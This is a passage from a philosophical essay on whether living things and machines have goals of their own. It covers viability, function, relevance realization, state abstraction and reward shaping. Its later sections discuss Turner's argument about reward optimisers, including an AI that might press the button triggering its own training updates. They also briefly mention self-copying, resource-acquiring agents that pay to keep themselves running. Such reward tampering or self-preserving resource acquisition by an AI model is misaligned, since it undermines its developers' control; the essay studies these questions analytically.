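where the terms stand for growth, the backward reaction and decay. If food stays at 1.4, the rate is zero at three levels of A: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. A cell that starts at A = 3 has a rate of about +1.28, so it grows until it settles at 7.57. A cell that starts at A = 1 has a rate of about −0.38 and shrinks to nothing. When food stays below about 1.09, every cell shrinks to nothing, however large it was.

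The limits of survival therefore follow from the reaction rates and depend on the food supply as well as the cell. Barandiaran and Egbert call a cell viable if it would survive with food at its present level, and precarious if it is alive but will die unless food increases. A cell is terminal if it has declined so far that food can't increase fast enough to save it, perhaps because its membrane limits how quickly food enters.

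A cell with A = 3 and food at 1.0 is shrinking, but an immediate rise in food to 1.12 would save it. If the rise comes only when A has fallen to 1, food has to go above 2.15. Barandiaran and Egbert use this to define a measure they call the normative field. At each point in the precarious region, it gives the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to safety in time. The size of that increase measures how badly the cell is failing.

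To model behaviour, they put the metabolism inside a body that swims across a patch of food that is densest in the middle. The body swims straight while food is increasing and turns in a random direction when food is decreasing, much like the gut bacterium *E. coli*. (In another version it always heads directly towards more food.) Its behaviour follows the norm if the changes in food that its movement causes correlate positively with the normative field. A body wired backwards, to swim straight only while food is decreasing, would need food just as much, but its behaviour would violate the norm. The model can therefore represent a mistake, which a model of metabolism alone cannot.

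The swimmer is less adaptive than Di Paolo's definition requires, though. It responds to changes in food but not to its own condition, so it would swim the same way whether it was full or starving. Barandiaran and Egbert also added the swimming mechanism to a metabolism that does nothing to build or repair it. In a real bacterium, the metabolism that needs the sugar also makes the proteins that drive the swimming.

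### Whether a need is a norm

The cell in the model has two stable states, at 7.57 and 0, which Barandiaran and Egbert call living and dead. Nothing in the equation makes either state better, although most readers will agree that living is. With other labels, much the same equation could describe a spreading fire.

This is a case of David Hume's problem that no description of how things are seems to entail how they ought to be. A bacterium without sugar will cease to exist, but so will a puddle in the sun, and nobody infers that sunshine is bad for the puddle. *Living systems* similarly argues that the language of purpose and value is usually out of place in describing nature, and asks whether living things are different enough to need it.

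Barandiaran and Egbert's reply comes from Kant. On this view, a thing's norms follow from what makes it possible, whatever it happens to do. In their example, truthfulness is a norm of communication because nobody could communicate if everybody lied all the time. Likewise, taking in food is a norm for a bacterium because the bacterium couldn't exist otherwise. But this norm is only conditional. A bacterium must have food if it is to exist, just as a puddle must have shade. The bacterium, unlike the puddle, acts to get what it needs, but that difference doesn't explain why its continued existence is worth anything.

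Jonas tried to supply the missing value from experience. He held that people know from the inside what it is to want to go on living, and can recognise the same striving in other creatures, even in bacteria that swim away from a harmful chemical. As Weber and Varela quote him, "life can only be known by life". But a person's wish to live is evidence only about people. A bacterium's swimming can be explained by chemistry without assuming a wish, and the swimmer in Barandiaran and Egbert's model does much the same with a few lines of code. Also, if Jonas is right about bacteria, the standard comes from their having a point of view, and self-maintenance is only a sign that they have one.

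A more modest reading avoids both difficulties. People say that drought is bad for a tree without supposing that the tree minds. They mean that the tree keeps itself alive and needs water to do so. On this reading, the argument shows that living things, unlike puddles, have needs of their own, but not that they have aims. Finding out whether a bacterium pursues sugar, or merely moves in ways that usually lead to it, would take the same kind of test as finding out whether the robot pursues mats.

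### Salmon, sperm and geese

Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. The journey is among the most purposeful things a salmon does, but it would be a failure if success meant staying alive. Jonas saw that survival can't be the whole standard. He wrote that if lasting were all that mattered, life should never have begun, since a stone lasts better. What matters is the identity of the thing that lasts, but it is hard to say which identity a salmon preserves by dying.

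The same problem affects parts of organisms. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno hold that a part has a function only if it helps maintain the organisation that maintains it. Kidneys meet this condition, but sperm doesn't, because it does nothing to maintain the animal that makes it. Greylag geese give calls that stop their young from trying to fly too soon, and these calls don't help maintain the parent either. Defenders of the account responded in 2011 that a parent and its offspring together form an "encompassing system" that maintains itself across generations, and that sperm helps maintain this larger system.

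Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that this repair gives up the theory's main advantage, which was that a part's function depended on what the part does now and not on its ancestry. The semen of a donkey alive today may help to produce another donkey, but it exists because earlier semen produced this one. A loop in which semen helps to maintain itself therefore has to include the donkey's ancestors, and then the function rests on history, as it does in theories that derive function from natural selection. The only way they see to avoid this is to count all the semen in a line of donkeys as a single scattered object, which they call outlandish.

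They then extend the point to donkeys' hearts, which have also helped to keep the line of donkeys going, and the line has produced more hearts. If ancestry settles what semen is for, they see no principled reason why it shouldn't settle what hearts are for.

Mossio and Saborido, in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that Artiga and Martínez wrongly take the system in question to be the lineage. They say closure is a pattern of mutual dependence described without reference to time, so the order in which donkeys produced one another doesn't matter. This keeps history out of the definition but creates a problem for the argument about goals. Starving is bad for a living donkey, but it is unclear how anything could be good or bad for a pattern described without reference to time.

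The dispute doesn't change what the bacterium needs. A bacterium that formed by chance yesterday, with no ancestors, would still starve without sugar. But the dispute makes it harder to derive all of an organism's purposes from its staying alive. Selection for leaving descendants can explain the salmon's journey and the goose's call, which an individual's own survival doesn't explain.

### What a machine would need

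On one view, no machine could meet the conditions of the argument. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, draws on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed has a purpose only because people make it and use it for sleeping. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts. Designers and users impose their ends on these systems through training and deployment, while the silicon conducts electricity because of its own nature, just as a bed burns because it is wood.

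Fourie allows that an AI system may still act to preserve itself. If people impose a goal that takes a long time to achieve, the system has to keep operating to achieve it. For example, a mat robot scored over a whole week may learn to seek the charging post. It then protects itself for the sake of the mats, whereas on Jonas's view a bacterium's other needs come from its need to survive.

This view is weak because it classifies things by their origin. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, but suppose chemists managed it. The cell would be an artefact because people designed and assembled it, but it would also rebuild its own membrane and starve without sugar, like any other cell. Fourie could answer that the chemists had made a natural thing. In that case, being made by people doesn't prevent a system from having goals of its own, and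 we have to look at what the system does.

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio took that approach in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They observed that when engineers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, the question of whose goals remains open. They proposed robots with soft bodies that can be harmed, sensors to monitor the body's condition, and a controller to keep it within safe limits. They suggested that such a robot might come to judge events by their effect on its body, and that this could be the machine equivalent of feeling. They were proposing a research programme and had not built the robot.

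A vulnerable body would limit which critics could last. The mat robot could survive a critic that scored an empty battery highly, but a soft robot whose critic scored cuts highly would tear itself apart, and the critic would stop working.

A system can be vulnerable without producing itself, though. A wine glass can break, but it does nothing to keep itself whole. A soft robot that avoids sharp objects does help to keep itself whole, but as long as technicians mend its skin and replace its worn parts, they do most of the work of maintaining it.

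López-Díaz and Gershenson require more than a body that can be harmed. They distinguish four properties that other writers often conflate. Autonomy means that a system regenerates, from within, the structures that control its own processes, as a cell remakes its enzymes. Goal-directedness is "viability-biased maintenance", or activity that tends to keep the system able to go on. Agency also requires anticipation, so that the system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on what may happen. A system is open-ended if it can also rebuild the conditions its future survival depends on. A system may have some of these properties without the others, and López-Díaz and Gershenson want experiments to determine which it has.

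By these definitions, a soft robot that backs away before a blade touches it would show some anticipation, and its behaviour would favour its own survival. But it would not be autonomous until it could make its own skin, sensors and motors, and the tools it used to make them.

### The robot's battery and the network's weights

The argument's first step does not apply to the mat robot. Driving to the charging post keeps the robot running, but it stays intact with a flat battery, so nothing it does keeps it in existence.

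If "the robot" means the running and not the machine, then its activity does keep it going and can fail. Barandiaran and Egbert say that a system loses its viability when it can no longer sustain itself, which usually happens before it falls apart. A robot with a flat battery can no longer sustain its running, because it can't drive to the post. But running doesn't build anything, and it wears out the motors and the camera a little faster, whereas a cell's activity replaces the cell's parts. A flat robot also starts again as soon as it has power, while a starved bacterium doesn't revive when someone adds sugar. Some living things can restart, though, since frozen embryos can develop normally after years with their metabolism stopped.

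The robots that copy themselves in the hall come closer, because they lose their weights for good when their batteries run out. But this happens only because a program erases the weights. If the designers switched that program off, the weights would last whether or not the robots charged. A cell is precarious without any such program, because its own parts are always decaying.

A trained network stored on a disk does nothing to stay in existence. Its weights are a file of numbers, and the file lasts equally well whether the network's answers are good or bad. Jonas, in a passage that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, contrasted living things with the "mere inertial persistence of a substance", which describes the file well. Disks fail over decades, so engineers have to preserve the file by copying it to new ones.

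A language model's answers affect how long it lasts, because companies keep the models that people like and retire the rest. This doesn't show that the model has goals of its own. How well a hammer drives nails also affects whether people keep it, and they decide based on what they want from it. A lapdog depends on pleasing its owner too, but its body keeps making blood and skin, and it would need the same things even if its owner stopped caring about it.

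A harder case would be an AI agent that looked after its own operation. Fourie mentions that researchers already test whether models can copy themselves and acquire resources. Suppose such an agent had to earn money to rent the computer it ran on, and the owner deleted its weights when the payments stopped. The agent's own work would then keep it in existence, and that work could fail. It would still depend on others to make and repair its chips, but a bacterium also depends on sugar it doesn't make. If someone had kept a copy of the weights elsewhere, though, the agent could be restarted unchanged after it ran out of money.

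## Whether relevance depends on the system

A bacterium needs sugar, so sugar matters to it in a way that the colour of its laboratory dish does not. Early in the twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "Umwelt" to mean the world as it exists for one kind of animal, containing only what the animal can perceive and what affects how it acts. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, compare what water is like for a porpoise and for a paramecium, a single-celled creature. Water is as thick as syrup to something as small as a paramecium, which has to drill its way through. The thickness hardly affects a porpoise, which instead has to deal with how water flows around its large moving body.

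The psychologist James Gibson described surroundings by what they allow an animal to do, and called these possibilities affordances. An open door, for example, affords walking through. Affordances depend on the animal as well as the object. A cat flap is a way out for a cat but not for a horse, which we can confirm by measuring the flap and the animals. Jaeger and colleagues call such features "transjective" because they arise between an animal and its world, and are neither purely objective nor purely subjective. Like other enactive thinkers, they also hold that an organism brings forth its own world of meaning. The cat flap example doesn't support that stronger claim, since the flap would fit the cat even if the cat never wanted to go out.

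### The frame problem

Even when an animal's or a robot's needs are clear, it can be hard to pick out the features of a situation that bear on them. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow version of this difficulty, which they called the frame problem. A program that reasons in logic has to be able to derive that moving a mat has no effect on the colour of the walls or the weight of the lamp, but its programmers can't write a separate rule for every fact that an action doesn't change. Philosophers, including Dennett, later used the name for the broader problem of how to take account of what matters without first checking everything.

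Suppose the mat robot has to decide whether it can safely cross the room. A towel on the floor might catch in its wheels. The number of floor tiles and the day of the week almost certainly make no difference, but if the robot checked every such fact to make sure, it would never set off. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) finds the same difficulty in translation, where the text, the dictionaries and the conventions of two languages offer too many possibilities for a translator to search them all.

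Three formal definitions of relevance avoid part of this problem by starting from a list of possible situations. They differ in what a feature must be relevant to.

### Features that affect reward or what happens next

A reinforcement learner has less to learn if it can treat several situations as the same. Researchers call this state abstraction. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) describes a strict version, in which two states s₁ and s₂ belong in the same group only if, for every action a and every group G,

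R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

R is the reward for the action, and P is the probability that the action leads to a state in group G. A feature is irrelevant if changing that feature alone never moves a state into a different group.

Suppose a simplified mat robot has eight states, defined by whether it is on the mat, whether its battery is charged and whether the lamp is green. This robot uses a solar panel instead of a charging post, so it can charge anywhere. It can either drive or charge. Driving moves it onto or off the mat and uses up the charge, but does nothing if the battery is flat. Charging fills the battery. The lamp changes colour at random, and the robot earns a point each time it arrives on the mat.

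The lamp affects neither the points nor what happens next, so each green state merges with the matching red one. This leaves four states, which can't merge any further. Only a charged robot off the mat can earn a point immediately. Of the other three, only a flat robot off the mat can reach that state by charging once. On the mat, only a charged robot can drive off.

Suppose the designers add a point for every step on which the lamp is green. States with different lamp colours then earn different rewards, so all eight states are distinct again, even though nothing in the room has changed and the robot can't affect the lamp. If the designers instead reward only a charged battery, as a stand-in for survival, neither the lamp nor the mat matters, and only two distinct states remain.

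| What earns points | Features that matter | States left | Who chose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving on the mat | Mat and battery | 4 | The designers, who wrote the scoring code |
| Arriving on the mat, and a green lamp | All three | 8 | The designers, who added a line to it |
| A charged battery | Battery | 2 | Whoever decided that staying charged counts as survival |

Relevance depends on the robot's body as well as the reward. If the robot could charge only when off the mat, its position would affect its battery, and four states would remain if only survival counted. If it had no wheels and the designers rewarded only arriving on the mat, no action could earn a point, and all eight states would merge into one. Gibson's affordances depend on the animal's body in the same way.

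The result also depends on what the grouping has to preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five kinds of state abstraction, from one that keeps the whole model of rewards and next states to one meant to keep only the best action. With points for the mat, the robot's best action is to drive when charged and to charge when flat, so it needs to know only the state of its battery. Whether it is on the mat affects how soon the next point comes but not which action is best.

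These calculations were easy because the rules of the toy room are known. In a talk on when a learner should ignore a feature, Jong and Stone point out that the strict test requires the true model of the environment, and that discovering this kind of structure can be harder than learning how to act. Defining relevance therefore doesn't by itself provide a way to find out what is relevant.

### Information about a chosen variable

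Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, define the relevant information in one signal as the information it gives about another. In a recording of speech, for example, what is relevant depends on whether the listener wants to know the words or who is speaking. The method looks for a short code, X̃, for the original signal, X, that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

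I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y)

Y is the variable of interest, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable gives about another. The first term measures how much detail the code keeps, and the second measures how much it reveals about Y. The number β sets how much detail is worth keeping to preserve information about Y, and at β = 0 the best code keeps no detail.

If the robot's eight states are equally likely, it takes three bits to identify one of them. If Y is the colour of the lamp, a one-bit code keeps all the relevant information, and the mat and the battery are irrelevant. If Y is instead whether driving would earn a point immediately, it is true in two of the eight states and contains about 0.81 bits. For any β above 1, the best code then has two words, one for "charged and off the mat" and one for everything else. State abstraction divided "everything else" into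 three groups because they lead to different futures, but this code merges them because Y concerns only the next step.

Tishby and colleagues wanted to improve on an older theory of compression, in which an engineer first has to specify how bad each kind of error is. They objected that specifying this arbitrarily amounts to choosing features arbitrarily. Their method works out how bad each error is from a second variable, Y, but someone still has to choose Y. They acknowledge that this choice determines which features are relevant.

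### Information that keeps a system in existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that definitions of this kind capture what is meaningful to a scientist who assigns the goal, and not to the system. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to go on existing. To measure it, they compare the system's viability, V, after some period with what it would have been if something had scrambled the match between system and environment at the start:

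ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

One of their examples is a population of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If someone moved the birds to random forests, their memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would die within a year. Moving rocks to different fields would not make them crumble sooner. Information can also reduce a system's chances of survival. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better if that information were scrambled.

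Scrambling all the information shows that some of it matters, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore look for the smallest amount of information that would preserve the system's full viability. They imagine a system with one bit of information about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits that do nothing for its survival, so only the first bit is meaningful.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as negative entropy, where entropy is roughly how widely the system's possible states are spread out. Suppose birds that find food all end up in one living state, while dead birds decay into any of 1,024 equally likely states. If every bird finds food, the entropy is 0. If scrambling their information about the food's location makes half of them starve, the entropy is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits, so that single bit of information adds six bits of viability. But a population frozen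 solid in identical poses would also have zero entropy, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being able to maintain itself. They could have used the probability of being in a viable state instead, but nobody can list those states even for *E. coli*. According to one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of its atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million.

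Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure and state abstraction can give different results for the robot in the original room. The charging post affects whether the robot keeps running, so state abstraction with a reward for a charged battery would count the post as relevant. But if the trained network registers the post and never uses that information, scrambling the information would change nothing, and the robot would have no semantic information about the post. The results differ because state abstraction counts a feature if some action could exploit it, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert count only information that affects what the system actually does.

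Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that the scientist chooses the viability function, the system's boundary, the length of time and the starting conditions, even though the reference point, the system's continued existence, seems to come from the system itself. For example, information about a robot's battery charge is information about the environment if the boundary is drawn around the network alone, but not if it is drawn around the whole robot, because the battery is then part of the system.

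They defend their choice by arguing that viability applies to any physical system, that almost every other goal requires continued existence, and that it may eventually be possible to derive viability from a system's own dynamics. The second reason shows only that survival is a useful means to most goals, not that it is the system's own goal, and salmon that die after spawning are an exception even to that. The third is more promising. Barandiaran and Egbert derived viability from the dynamics of their simulated cell, although they also had to decide to call one of its stable states "living".

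Under all three definitions, relevance is a matter of fact once someone has set the reference point, which need not be the system's own.

### The argument from relevance realization

Jaeger and colleagues argue that it does have to belong to the system. They call the process of picking out what matters relevance realization, a term from a 2012 paper by the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and others. (Vervaeke is also one of Jaeger's co-authors.) Their argument has four main premises:

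1. The world doesn't come as a well-defined problem, because any situation has an indefinite number of features that might matter.
2. A feature's relevance depends on an agent's goals and on whether the feature helps or hinders them.
3. An algorithm works within a set of terms that someone fixed in advance.
4. An algorithm's goals are also imposed from outside.

They conclude that algorithms cannot determine what is relevant and that, since organisms can, what organisms do can't be entirely algorithmic. *Varieties of agency*, the editorial introducing the collection that includes their article, summarises their view as the claim that artificial systems have no problem of relevance to solve.

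Jaeger and colleagues say that an organism's goals, actions and affordances continually reshape one another. Once a person learns to swim, for instance, a river becomes something they can cross, and the far bank becomes a place worth trying to reach. Jaeger and colleagues hold that nobody could list all such possibilities before they arise.

### Does an undefined world defeat algorithms?

The first premise uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, such as chess, where someone can list every possibility, and large worlds, such as a room, where nobody can. Jaeger and colleagues place algorithms in small worlds by definition. That suits a chess program, but a robot drives around the same room as a rat, and a towel that no designer thought of can jam the robot's wheels. The robot receives only a grid of camera pixels, but a rat's senses also leave out most of what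 is in the room.

The premise does show a limit of the formal definitions. Each starts with a list of states, so none can be used to explain how a feature gets onto the list.

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that treating relevance as a search problem leads to an infinite regress. People cope with hard problems by using rules of thumb, but they can't choose a suitable rule until they know what kind of problem they face, which already requires picking out its relevant features. If picking out those features is itself a search problem, that search needs its own limits, and so on forever.

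But the regress arises only if every selection depends on an earlier search. A bacterium's receptors respond to sugar and not to most other molecules, so it never has to search through them. Jaeger and colleagues describe its responses as evolved habits, which it cannot change by learning. A trained network can stop the regress in the same way, because its weights already make it respond to some patterns and not others. These responses may fail in a new room, just as a bacterium's can fail when a sugar gradient leads it to something dangerous.

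They also argue that relevant features share no property that could support a universal theory of relevance. This is true of the features, but it doesn't rule out a general procedure for finding them. One short program can find the largest number in any column, even though the largest numbers in different columns needn't share any other property. State abstraction likewise applies one rule to every reward and gets different answers for different rewards. The incomplete list remains a harder problem.

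### Features that nobody coded

Taken literally, the third premise conflicts with what trained networks do. The first layer of AlexNet, the image classifier, learned to respond to edges and patches of colour without being told to. Networks can learn such features without labels or rewards. In 2021, Allen, Parikh and colleagues trained networks without a reward signal to turn raw observations into a compact description of the situation. The networks had to work out which action had led from one observation to the next, which favours features that the agent's own actions affect. They also had to tell whether two observations were consecutive.

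In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) describe more striking experiments, in which an evolutionary search designed circuits on a configurable chip to guide a robot by sight. The search could vary the size of the transistors and how they were connected. The resulting circuits also relied on faint electrical effects peculiar to the chip, and they worked much less well on another chip, or even on a different part of the same one. The researchers had set up the search without reference to these effects.

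Jaeger and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that even in unsupervised learning, where a system has no labels, the programmer supplies the frame indirectly. The frame then consists of the pixels, the arithmetic and the training rule. That makes the premise true but much weaker, because a single bacterium also starts with receptors and chemical pathways that it didn't choose. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the bacterium's ancestors acquired these without a programmer. But then the contrast is about where a system's frame came from, and no longer about whether it has one.

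They might also reply that evolution can produce new kinds of things, whereas an algorithm can only rearrange what it started with. Ray's simulation casts doubt on this. Its memory had a finite number of possible states, and in principle someone could have listed them all before the first run. The list would have included every state that contained parasites, but it wouldn't have identified them as parasites. Similarly, a complete list of the ways to arrange the atoms in a pond wouldn't identify the predators. New kinds of things can therefore arise at a higher level even if every low-level state can be listed in advance.

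### Has anyone shown that relevance is non-computable?

A process is computable if a step-by-step procedure could work out what it does. Jaeger and colleagues claim that organisms can realize relevance and algorithms can't, and they infer from this that relevance realization is not fully computable. But whether algorithms can realize relevance is the point in dispute, so the inference adds no evidence.

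Jaeger and colleagues turn to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen for independent support. Rosen described organisms as systems in which everything that drives a process, such as an enzyme, is produced by another process in the same system, and he argued that no algorithmic model could capture such a system completely. Jaeger and colleagues say that he showed this rigorously, but they also call it his conjecture and introduce its consequences with "if true". They compare his claim with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The comparison helps explain the idea, but Gödel's theorem concerns formal proofs and doesn't establish anything about the chemistry of a cell.

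Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think a non-computable ingredient in life or mind is worth investigating, but they treat it as a hypothesis that needs evidence. Mathematicians have proved that, for some models of physical systems, no algorithm can answer certain questions in every case. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are cautious because these models rely on some form of infinity, such as unlimited memory or perfectly precise quantities, and nobody has shown that nature contains it. They also expect any non-computable ingredient to play a small role, since organisms depend on processes that work reliably.

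Even with proof that organisms do something non-computable, Jaeger and colleagues would still have to explain how a non-computable process helps an organism find food. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands give radioactive decay as a likely example of non-computable behaviour, because no algorithm can predict when an atom will decay, but an atom doesn't pick out anything relevant by decaying.

An undated blog review, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, replies to Jaeger and colleagues. The reviewer, who works with Gershenson, objects that they count only what a conventional computer does as computation. He or she cites several attempts to represent Rosen's systems computationally, including one that uses a network of communicating machines to avoid circular definitions. The reviewer also proposes that life is a form of hypercomputation, which is computation that no conventional computer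 could do even with unlimited time and memory. This proposal leaves most of what Jaeger and colleagues say about conventional computers unchallenged, and nobody has built a hypercomputer.

Vervaeke's earlier account gives another reason to doubt that relevance must be non-computable. It explains relevance realization as the allocation of limited effort among competing strategies, such as exploring and using what one already knows. Jaeger and colleagues describe this account as computational, but object that it takes the agent's goals for granted. Their objection shifts the dispute from computation to where goals come from.

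### Whether an imposed goal is enough

Someone else's goal can guide a judgement of relevance. A translator whose client chose the text and its purpose can still tell that a pun matters in an advertisement but would be out of place in a safety manual. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the translator also has goals of her own, such as earning a living. Wanting to earn a living may explain why she took the job, but it doesn't help her decide what to do with the pun.

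*Realize What Matters* (2026) cites Jaeger and colleagues, but turns relevance realization into principles for organising large amounts of text so that a computer system can reason about it. The task determines what is relevant, whether or not the system set the task itself.

Jaeger and colleagues use "relevant" in a different sense, in which a feature is relevant for a system only if it affects something at stake for that system. They write that without wants of your own, "you cannot realize what is relevant for you". Kroner (2025), in *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, builds on their work and similarly ties meaning to what affects a living thing's viability and flourishing. If relevance is defined this way, it follows that nothing is relevant for a system with nothing at stake, and the argument about algorithms is unnecessary. The question is then whether a machine could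 have needs of its own, which depends on how it maintains itself and not on whether its program is an algorithm.

The stronger claim, that an algorithm cannot find what is relevant to a goal unless the goal is its own, can be tested. Suppose the designers stretch a rope across the room, and the robot has never encountered one before. If the robot keeps driving into the rope, it has missed something relevant to reaching the mat. If it finds a way around, it has taken the rope into account, even though the designers chose the mat as its goal. A rat might do much better, but that would be a difference in skill, and it might come more from the rat's experience with obstacles than from its need to eat.

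Some systems respond selectively without having any obvious goal. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe Bittorio, a program that Varela and two co-authors used in a 1991 book to illustrate the enactive view. It simulates a ring of simple cells that changes from one stable pattern to another only in response to certain sequences of outside events. The program's rule makes those sequences significant to the ring, but only in the sense that other sequences don't have the same effect. Varela and his co-authors did not claim that Bittorio had meaningful experience.

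Some theorists who start from autopoiesis would describe a bacterium in much the same way as the robot. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands explain that, in these theorists' account of cognition, observers read purposes into simple organisms, just as people say that a virus is looking for a host. On this theory, the bacterium swims towards sugar because of how it is built, and neither it nor the robot determines what is relevant.

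## How far reward determines what a trained system pursues

When the designers added a point for a green lamp, the lamp became relevant to earning points. That result concerns the best policy for a given reward, but a real network has to learn its policy through training. A natural guess is that training on reward makes a network reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward, and not for the sake of the task. A reward-seeking mat robot would drive to the mat only for the point, and it would abandon the mat if it could get points some other way.

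### One step of training

Suppose the robot meets an obstacle and can pass it on the left or on the right. A simple policy gives each option a score, θ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(left) = exp(θ_left) / (exp(θ_left) + exp(θ_right))

After the robot acts, policy-gradient training changes each score by

learning rate × reward × ∂ log P(action taken) / ∂θ

The derivative measures how a small rise in that score would change the log-probability of what the robot just did. It equals 1 minus the option's probability for the option the robot took, and the negative of the option's probability for the other.

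Both scores start at 0, so each option has a probability of 0.5. The learning rate is 1. The robot goes left and earns 1 point, so the score for left rises by 1 − 0.5 to 0.5, and the score for right falls to −0.5. The probability of going left is now about 0.73. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.88, −1 would have lowered it to 0.27, and 0 would have left it at 0.5.

Reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier that sets the size and direction of the change to the weights. The designers could compute it on a laptop, update the weights and delete the number, and the robot would learn just as well. The procedure doesn't require the network to represent reward, but it doesn't rule this out either. A network that predicted its reward might choose better actions, and the formula would then strengthen whatever produced them.

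### Different rewards with the same best policy

The size of a reward is also a poor guide to what the best policy aims at. Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, which they call reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of addition never changes which policy is best. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ they add

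F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later reward.

Suppose the mat robot can be in the doorway, in the middle of the room or on the mat, where the run ends. It earns 1 point for reaching the mat, and γ is 0.9. The designers set the potential to 2 in the middle of the room and 0 in the other two positions.

| Move | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
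| Middle to doorway | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| Middle to mat | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

The robot now gains 1.8 points for reaching the middle and loses 1 point for reaching the mat. Driving to the mat is still the best policy. From the doorway, the trip is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9, the same as before. From the middle, the robot loses 1 point by driving on to the mat, a total of 1.19 by going back to the doorway first, and 2 by parking in the middle forever.

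The added rewards don't change which route is best because they cancel. Each state's potential is added on the move into it and subtracted on the move out, so the additions change the total for any run from s₀ that ends at potential zero by −Φ(s₀), whatever route it takes. Keramati and Gutkin's rewards for returning to balance have the same form when there is no discount, with drive as a negative potential, which is why their two animals earned the same total by different paths.

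If the designers forget the deductions and only give the robot 1.8 points each time it reaches the middle from the doorway, it scores highest by going back and forth between the two, which is worth about 9.5 points, compared with 2.7 for going to the mat. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a presentation of the theorem, cites a real case of this from 1998. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

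Klassen notes that the best potential for fast learning is the true value of each state, which here is 0.9 for the doorway and 1 for the middle. Both moves towards the mat then earn 0, while going back earns −0.19 and waiting earns about −0.1. The robot would learn to reach the mat without receiving a positive reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result from additions to all changes of reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

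These theorems make it hard to infer a system's aims from a list of its rewards. A robot trained with the new rewards can end up making all the same moves as one trained with the old rewards, even though only one of them was rewarded for arriving. This doesn't refute reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker would try to maximise its total reward, and both reward functions rank the routes in the same order.

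In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that receives plain rewards but starts with estimates higher by the potential. In the example, a learner that initially values the middle at 2 and a learner that starts at 0 but receives the shaped rewards both raise their estimate for the first move in proportion to 1.8. For a broad class of policies, an observer who saw only the learners' behaviour could not tell whether the designers had changed the reward or the initial estimates.

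### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, concluded from the way training updates work that reward usually doesn't become a trained system's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His example is a choice between eating pizza without getting reward and getting reward without eating pizza. By this definition, a system can be a reward optimiser even if it has no explicit representation of reward.

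Suppose the mat robot's designers put a switch on the wall that adds a point whenever the robot presses it, and stop giving points for the mat. A reward optimiser that knew about the change would go to the switch. Turner would expect the robot to keep going to the mat, at least until further training changed it. Each update strengthened whatever in the network had just led to reward, such as recognising the mat and steering towards it. If the robot never pressed a switch during training, no update connected seeing a switch with steering towards it.

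A system that learned what triggers its training updates wouldn't necessarily start pursuing the trigger. Turner imagines an AI that collects rubbish and has discovered that a button triggers the updates. It could predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future. But if it cares about getting rubbish into bins, that prediction is a reason to leave the button alone, because an AI devoted to the button would collect less rubbish.

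The most obvious objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that want it. Turner replies that training usually selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns a point exactly when it reaches a mat, one that wants points and one that wants to reach the mat do equally well. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he adds that people were selected for leaving descendants, yet this didn't become their main goal. Both points show that being selected for reward doesn't imply wanting it, though a trained system might still want it.

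Another of his comparisons is weaker. He asks why training in a blue room would lead an agent to act for the sake of reward any more than for the sake of blue walls. The walls are blue whether or not the agent succeeds, so caring about them wouldn't help it choose an action. Reward depends on what the agent does and accompanies success in every task the designers set, whereas a mat is present in only some of them.

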